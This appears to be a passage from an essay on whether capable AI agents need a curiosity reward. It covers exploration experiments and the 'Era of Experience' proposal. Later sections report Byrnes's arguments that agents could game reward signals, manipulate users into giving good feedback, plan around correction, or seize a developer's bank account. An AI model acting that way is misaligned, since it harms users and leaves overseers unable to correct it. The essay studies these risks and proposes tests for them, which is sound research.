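*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) reports a similar drawback. Experience from an explorer rewarded only for disagreement covered more situations, which helped agents that could not collect their own, but it also included many episodes unrelated to the task. On two hard tasks, making a four-legged robot run and moving an object with a robot arm, agents trained on this experience did much worse than those trained on experience aimed at the task. One advantage of a disposable explorer is that it can use information the final agents won't have. For example, *Individual Contributions as Intrinsic Exploration Scaffolds for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives its explorers a view of the whole scene.

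*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) applies the idea to language models that solve problems with checkable answers. The explorer earns a novelty bonus, but any correct answer scores higher than any wrong one, whatever the bonus's weight. A filter keeps correct answers of good quality and stops any one problem from dominating. A student model learns to imitate the remaining answers, then trains on correctness alone. Filtering for quality as well as correctness made a large difference, which suggests that many of the explorer's correct answers were poor in other ways.

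When the second policy trains on human approval, the reward model has to filter the replies, and it may overrate unusual ones and let them through, just as it can when it gates a novelty bonus. Unless people judged those replies first, the second policy would then learn to produce them even though it never receives a novelty reward.

### Habits and accidents

Curiosity can also affect behaviour after its reward is removed. *PEBBLE* keeps the same policy when it moves from maximising entropy to learning from human feedback, so a robot that learned to fling its limbs about in the first phase starts the second with that habit. People can reject the habit when they compare a clip that shows it with one that doesn't. But if both clips in every pair show it, people's choices contain no information about it, and the reward model may not learn to discourage it.

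For a language model with a drift penalty, we can calculate the size of the effect from the exact solution for RLHF. Suppose a curious opening phase makes rambling replies ten times as common as plain ones, and the penalty then measures drift from the resulting model. If people like both equally, rambling stays ten times as common however long training lasts. To make the two equally common, the reward model must score plain replies higher by $\beta \ln 10$, or about $2.3\beta$. Measuring drift from the model before the curious phase would avoid this. I expect such habits would be easy to miss in the robot experiments, because Lee and colleagues measured return and success rates, and a habit that doesn't interfere with the task would not lower either.

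Separating the jobs also doesn't make exploration safe. The explorer acts in the world while it learns, and its reward may favour situations because they are unfamiliar, including broken equipment or a distressed person. Balsells and colleagues list unsafe exploration first among GEAR's limitations, warning that it could end in catastrophe when real robots explore. Merk and colleagues avoided the danger by training their drone entirely in simulation before it flew. A tutor has no equally faithful simulator, so its explorer would probably have to practise on real pupils.

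## Whether capable agents need a reward for curiosity

Designers would have good reason to leave curiosity out of the reward if agents could become capable without it. Almost everyone in this dispute accepts that a capable agent has to investigate things it does not understand. They disagree about whether the agent must be rewarded for investigation itself, or whether an agent rewarded only for its task will investigate whenever the answer would help.

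In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (2023) separates three things people call curiosity: a pleasure they value for its own sake, a drive that evolution gave them, and a set of behaviours that help them understand the world. He argues that an effective AI needs only the behaviours. Similarly, a machine sent to fetch coffee doesn't need to fear death to avoid a truck, because it can work out that it can't deliver the coffee if it is crushed.

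### Exploring for the sake of the task

Suppose an agent has ten tries on two machines. The first pays 0.5 every time. The second either pays 1 every time or never pays anything, and the agent gives it a 40 per cent chance of being the paying kind. If the agent uses only the first machine, it earns 5. If it tests the second machine first, it earns 10 when that machine pays. When it doesn't, the agent goes back to the first machine and earns 4.5. The average is

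$$0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 4.5 = 6.7$$

An agent that maximises expected reward therefore tests the second machine, without any bonus, even though that machine's average payout is lower.

The same agent stops testing when it could not use the result. With $n$ tries left, testing the second machine is worth $0.7n - 0.3$ and the safe machine is worth $0.5n$, so testing is better only if at least two tries remain. With one try left, the agent takes the sure 0.5. Even with ten tries, it ignores the second machine if the chance that the machine pays is below one in eleven.

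The extra 1.7 is the value of information. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that a superintelligence would most likely explore on this basis. It considers the objection that nobody can calculate the benefit of examining an odd patch of soil that happens to hide treasure, so an agent without an instinct to look would miss it. It answers that an agent could learn from past cases that checking oddities is sometimes worthwhile, make checking them a policy, and refine that policy with experience. Giving such an agent a taste for discovery would be like giving a driver a drug that makes opening car doors delightful, so that the driver might keep opening and closing the door and never go anywhere.

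The supplement acknowledges that an AI rewarded early in training for exploring at random might develop its own drives for information. The agent might therefore still be curious even if the final reward leaves curiosity out.

### When the agent cannot do the sum

The calculation was easy because there were two machines and the agent knew the odds. With ten machines that can each pay or not pay, there are $20^{10}$ possible records of ten tries, or about ten trillion, and an ideal agent needs a plan for each one. Mathematicians have found shortcuts for independent machines, but these don't work for a robot in a building or a tutor in a conversation.

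The agent can also fail to explore because it is wrong about the odds. Suppose it wrongly gives the second machine a 5 per cent chance of paying. It then values testing at 4.775, less than the safe 5, so it never tests and never discovers its mistake. If the true chance is 40 per cent, not testing loses it 1.7 on average. A one-off curiosity reward of 0.23 for testing would be enough to change its choice, and if the agent's belief was right after all, testing would lose only 0.225 on average.

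An agent that has never found any reward is even worse off. Early in Montezuma's Revenge, an untrained agent has no points to trace back to a key or a door, so it has no basis for valuing finding either. One reply to Soares's post objects that although a superintelligent system could plan its investigations without a drive to investigate, it first has to become superintelligent, and a curiosity reward is an effective way to get there.

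Another reply to Soares holds that an agent trained on reward alone will explore when, and only when, exploring increases its reward. For exploring to help, the environment must contain something worth learning, and the agent must be able to remember it and have time to use it. In the example, an agent that cannot remember a test's result gains nothing from testing, and one that gets a new pair of machines after every try should always take the safe one.

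In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) tested these conditions by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to choose among three slot machines, with no bonus for exploring. The machines' odds stayed fixed for a random number of rounds and then changed. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect play, the model scored 0.70 when the odds lasted 30 rounds on average. Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks each machine with a probability equal to its chance of being the best, scored 0.61. The model scored 0.04 when the odds changed after every round, and −0.05 when they lasted 30 rounds on average but its memory was only 32 tokens. In a small grid with holes to avoid and a goal to find, performance again fell to about zero when the task stopped repeating or the memory was too short.

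Contrary to Rentschler and Roberts's prediction, training the model to maximize only the current round's reward barely hurt its performance on the slot machines, although information has no use within a single round. They attribute this to the model choosing almost at random when it has little evidence, which amounts to exploring. In the grid, where finding the goal takes many steps, the same change lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.41.

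These agents learned to explore, but their training did not depend on their own exploration, because Rentschler and Roberts generated all the training experience from random actions. Random actions sometimes reach the goal on a small grid, but they would almost never reach the distant rewards of a hard game. The experiment supports Soares's view of what a trained agent needs, but it does not show how to train one on harder tasks.

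*Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) starts from the principle that an agent with no chance to try again has no reason to explore, so it builds the chance to retry into the objective. Agents trained this way, without an exploration bonus, did about as well on Craftax, a large open-ended game, as agents trained with a carefully tuned bonus for varied actions. That bonus is a weak baseline, though, because it rewards randomness rather than discovery.

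### Writing curiosity in

Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, would include a reward for curiosity. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton called the reward function arbitrary because it depends on what the agent is for. But Sutton thought it should also reward the agent for understanding its environment better, as "sort of an intrinsic motivation".

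The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that capable agents need a reward for curiosity, but he thinks it makes them less safe. Designers already use curiosity rewards in games with distant goals, and even simple animals seem to have the drive. He expects developers of very capable agents to include it in the reward because training will fail without it. But an AI that values its own curiosity might hesitate to rescue someone from a burning house because it would like to see how people behave in a fire. Byrnes allows that developers could perhaps switch the drive off once the agent is clever enough to understand what its investigations are for, just as a person can read a tedious book to achieve another goal.

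In an online exchange with Byrnes, another writer made the stronger claim that curiosity and empowerment (the drive for control over one's surroundings) are nearly unavoidable in any agent with human-level learning ability, because the world, unlike an Atari game, displays no score, and almost every long-term goal first requires knowledge and control. The same writer called these drives completely unsafe by themselves and would use them only to get learning started. Byrnes offered the case of a developer who adds curiosity to a reward for increases in the developer's bank balance. The other writer replied that an agent more capable than the developer would do best by taking over the account, after which the developer would no longer matter. The agent's motive in this case comes from the reward for the balance, while curiosity makes the agent more capable.

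Soares also starts from the claim that most goals require knowledge, but he draws the opposite conclusion, that a capable agent will seek knowledge without a reward for doing so. The claim doesn't establish whether a less capable agent needs the reward.

A contrary forum post proposes curiosity as a route to alignment. It suggests that a curious AI would learn the value of empathy and cooperation by interacting with people, and would adapt better to situations its designers had not foreseen. One sympathetic reader added that a system trying to learn as fast as possible should want to preserve living things because they are harder to predict than lifeless ones. The reader conceded that it might also want to disturb them to see what happens. Soares rejects the argument, saying that keeping humans around is not the most efficient way to satisfy a drive for curiosity.

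Viteri and colleagues give another reason for doubt. Besides the bonuses that favoured a flickering display over a useful fact, they examined a method that rewards an agent for developing skills that an observer can tell apart. In their example, an agent with any of the best sets of skills looks at the one informative fact at most half the time. A curiosity reward therefore does not necessarily lead an agent to study what is most worth knowing, let alone people. Byrnes similarly suggests that a curious agent would also need a drive to attend to humans, since it could otherwise spend for ever on an endlessly complicated pattern.

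### Information inside the objective

Active inference, a theory of perception and action that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed, gives information a permanent place in the objective. In its usual form, the agent chooses the action $a$ with the lowest expected free energy:

$$G(a) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(s \mid o, a)\,\|\,q(s \mid a)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(o)\big]$$

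The first term is the expected information gain, where $q$ represents the agent's beliefs, $s$ is the hidden state of the world and $o$ is an observation. In the second term, $p(o)$ is a distribution that gives high probability to the observations the agent prefers.

The two machines show how this agent differs from one that maximises reward. Suppose the agent has one try left, and its preference for a payout $r$ is proportional to $e^{cr}$, where $c$ sets how strongly it prefers larger payouts. The safe machine then scores $0.5c$. The unknown machine scores $0.4c$ plus the information gain, which is 0.67 with natural logarithms. If $c$ is 5, the unknown machine scores higher, 2.67 against 2.5, so the agent spends its last try learning something it can never use. If $c$ is 10, the safe machine scores higher, 5 against 4.67.

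The strength of the preferences acts as the weight on information here, and designers do not set one separately. The information term for a machine is zero once the agent knows whether that machine pays.

Whether the curiosity term ever disappears overall depends on the agent's environment. The proof by Caron and colleagues that information gain fades assumes that the agent's initial beliefs allow for the environment's true rules. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed hold what they call the big world hypothesis. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026) summarises it as the view that the world is massively more complex than any agent. If so, the agent's picture of the world is always wrong somewhere, and a reward for growing understanding, of the kind Sutton suggested, might never run out. It would then compete with the approval reward for as long as the agent kept learning.

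### Letting users tune the reward

If designers add such signals, someone has to decide how much each one counts. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton propose that users do this through their feedback. They argue that relying on approval given before the results are known limits an agent, because it cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened, such as exam results for a language tutor, or heart rate, sleep and steps for a fitness coach. A person can also supply a grounded reward, for example by reporting whether a cake tasted good instead of judging the recipe.

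A neural network would select and combine these signals according to the user's goal, and the user's satisfaction would adjust the network. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation at two levels, which one can write as

$$\max_{\phi}\; U(\pi_\phi), \qquad \pi_\phi = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r_\phi(x_t)\Big]$$

Here $x_t$ is the list of signals at step $t$, $\phi$ determines how the reward $r_\phi$ combines them, $\pi_\phi$ is the policy that this reward produces, and $U$ is the user's satisfaction with that policy.

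Suppose a fitness coach earns 1 point for every thousand steps its user takes and 1 for every hour of sleep. A plan with 15,000 steps and 6 hours of sleep earns 21, and a gentler plan with 9,000 steps and 8 hours earns 17. The user complains of exhaustion, and the top level raises the value of an hour's sleep to 4. The gentler plan now earns 41 and the other earns 39. If the agent were also rewarded for its own learning, the user's complaints could lower the weight of that reward in the same way, so the designer would not have to guess the weight in advance. Silver and Sutton do not discuss this case, although it follows from their scheme and Sutton's remark to Patel.

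Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, objects that the agent could earn more reward by cheating. It could strap the step tracker to a paint shaker, drug the user to make them sleep longer, or bribe whoever runs the Spanish exam. In the example, a shaken tracker that records 100,000 steps earns more reward than both plans at either setting.

In podcast remarks that Byrnes quotes, Silver says that people would report their distress and the system would change its combination of signals before it did much damage, though he does not claim to have the answers. Byrnes replies that if human feedback is part of the reward, the agent can earn more by forcing people to give good feedback, or by changing people so that they show less distress. He also argues that a clever way of choosing among combinations of signals does not help if every combination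 leads a powerful agent to dangerous behaviour. He acknowledges that the proposal is vague and that he may have misread its structure.

The structure does matter, because it changes the agent's motive. An agent trained only on the lower-level reward gains nothing directly from pleasing the user, but it may gain from stopping the user from changing a reward it already earns easily. If user satisfaction is the agent's overall objective, as Silver and Sutton suggest in a footnote that it can be viewed, the agent has a direct reason to influence the user. The tutor that pushed one style on every pupil had a weaker version of that motive.

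Byrnes's argument is strongest for an agent that can hide its actions or resist correction. For a weaker agent, the upper level would work much as Silver describes. The user would notice the absurd step count and complain, and the reward would change. Byrnes accepts that developers can fix today's agents in roughly this way. He expects the method to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, possibly without much warning, because developers would already have trained away clumsier attempts to avoid correction. He says a reward that covers only the next hour would reduce the danger, but the agent would lose the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

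Silver and Sutton have both since started companies to build agents that learn from experience. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* connects the company with the 2025 paper and reports that it aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence". Sutton left John Carmack's company, Keen, in July 2026 to start his own laboratory, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. He founded the laboratory, Oak Lab, with Javed, and it aims to build agents that never stop learning.

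### Observations that would separate the positions

An experiment could train agents of increasing size on tasks whose rewards are hard to find. One group would have a curiosity reward throughout, another would lose it halfway, and a third would never have it. All the agents would need memory and recurring tasks, and they would have to collect their own experience, unlike the agents that Rentschler and Roberts trained. If the third group caught up as the agents grew, capable agents would not need the reward. If it stayed stuck at every size while the second group kept exploring after the reward ended, Byrnes would be right that agents need the reward at first and can later do without it. The performance of Forbes and colleagues' agents in Montezuma's Revenge collapsed as their bonus shrank to zero, which is a bad sign for removing the reward, but those agents were far from understanding why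 exploration was useful.

A test of whether capable agents need a curiosity reward would have to use agents that start without human text. A language model has been trained on many accounts of people investigating things, so its success without a curiosity reward would not show that an agent learning from scratch could do the same.

A second test would show whether a trained agent treats information as a means or an end. Researchers could offer it the two machines and tell it that it has one try left. An agent that seeks information only for the sake of reward would take the sure 0.5, while one that values information in itself may try the unknown machine. The test works whatever reward the agent trained on, so it could also detect the drives that Yudkowsky and Soares concede in their supplement may arise by accident. Researchers would need to run many variations, because an agent might also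 choose the unknown machine by misjudging the odds.

Silver and Byrnes disagree about whether correction can keep pace with an agent as it becomes more capable. To test this, researchers could simulate users whose satisfaction the agent can raise either by serving them or, with some effort, by hiding problems and changing what they want. Wan and colleagues' simulated pupils could not provide this test because their preferences were fixed. If the upper level kept detecting the manipulation as agents became more capable, that would support Silver's hope. Byrnes predicts that it would detect clumsy attempts but would record only satisfied users once agents passed some level of ability.
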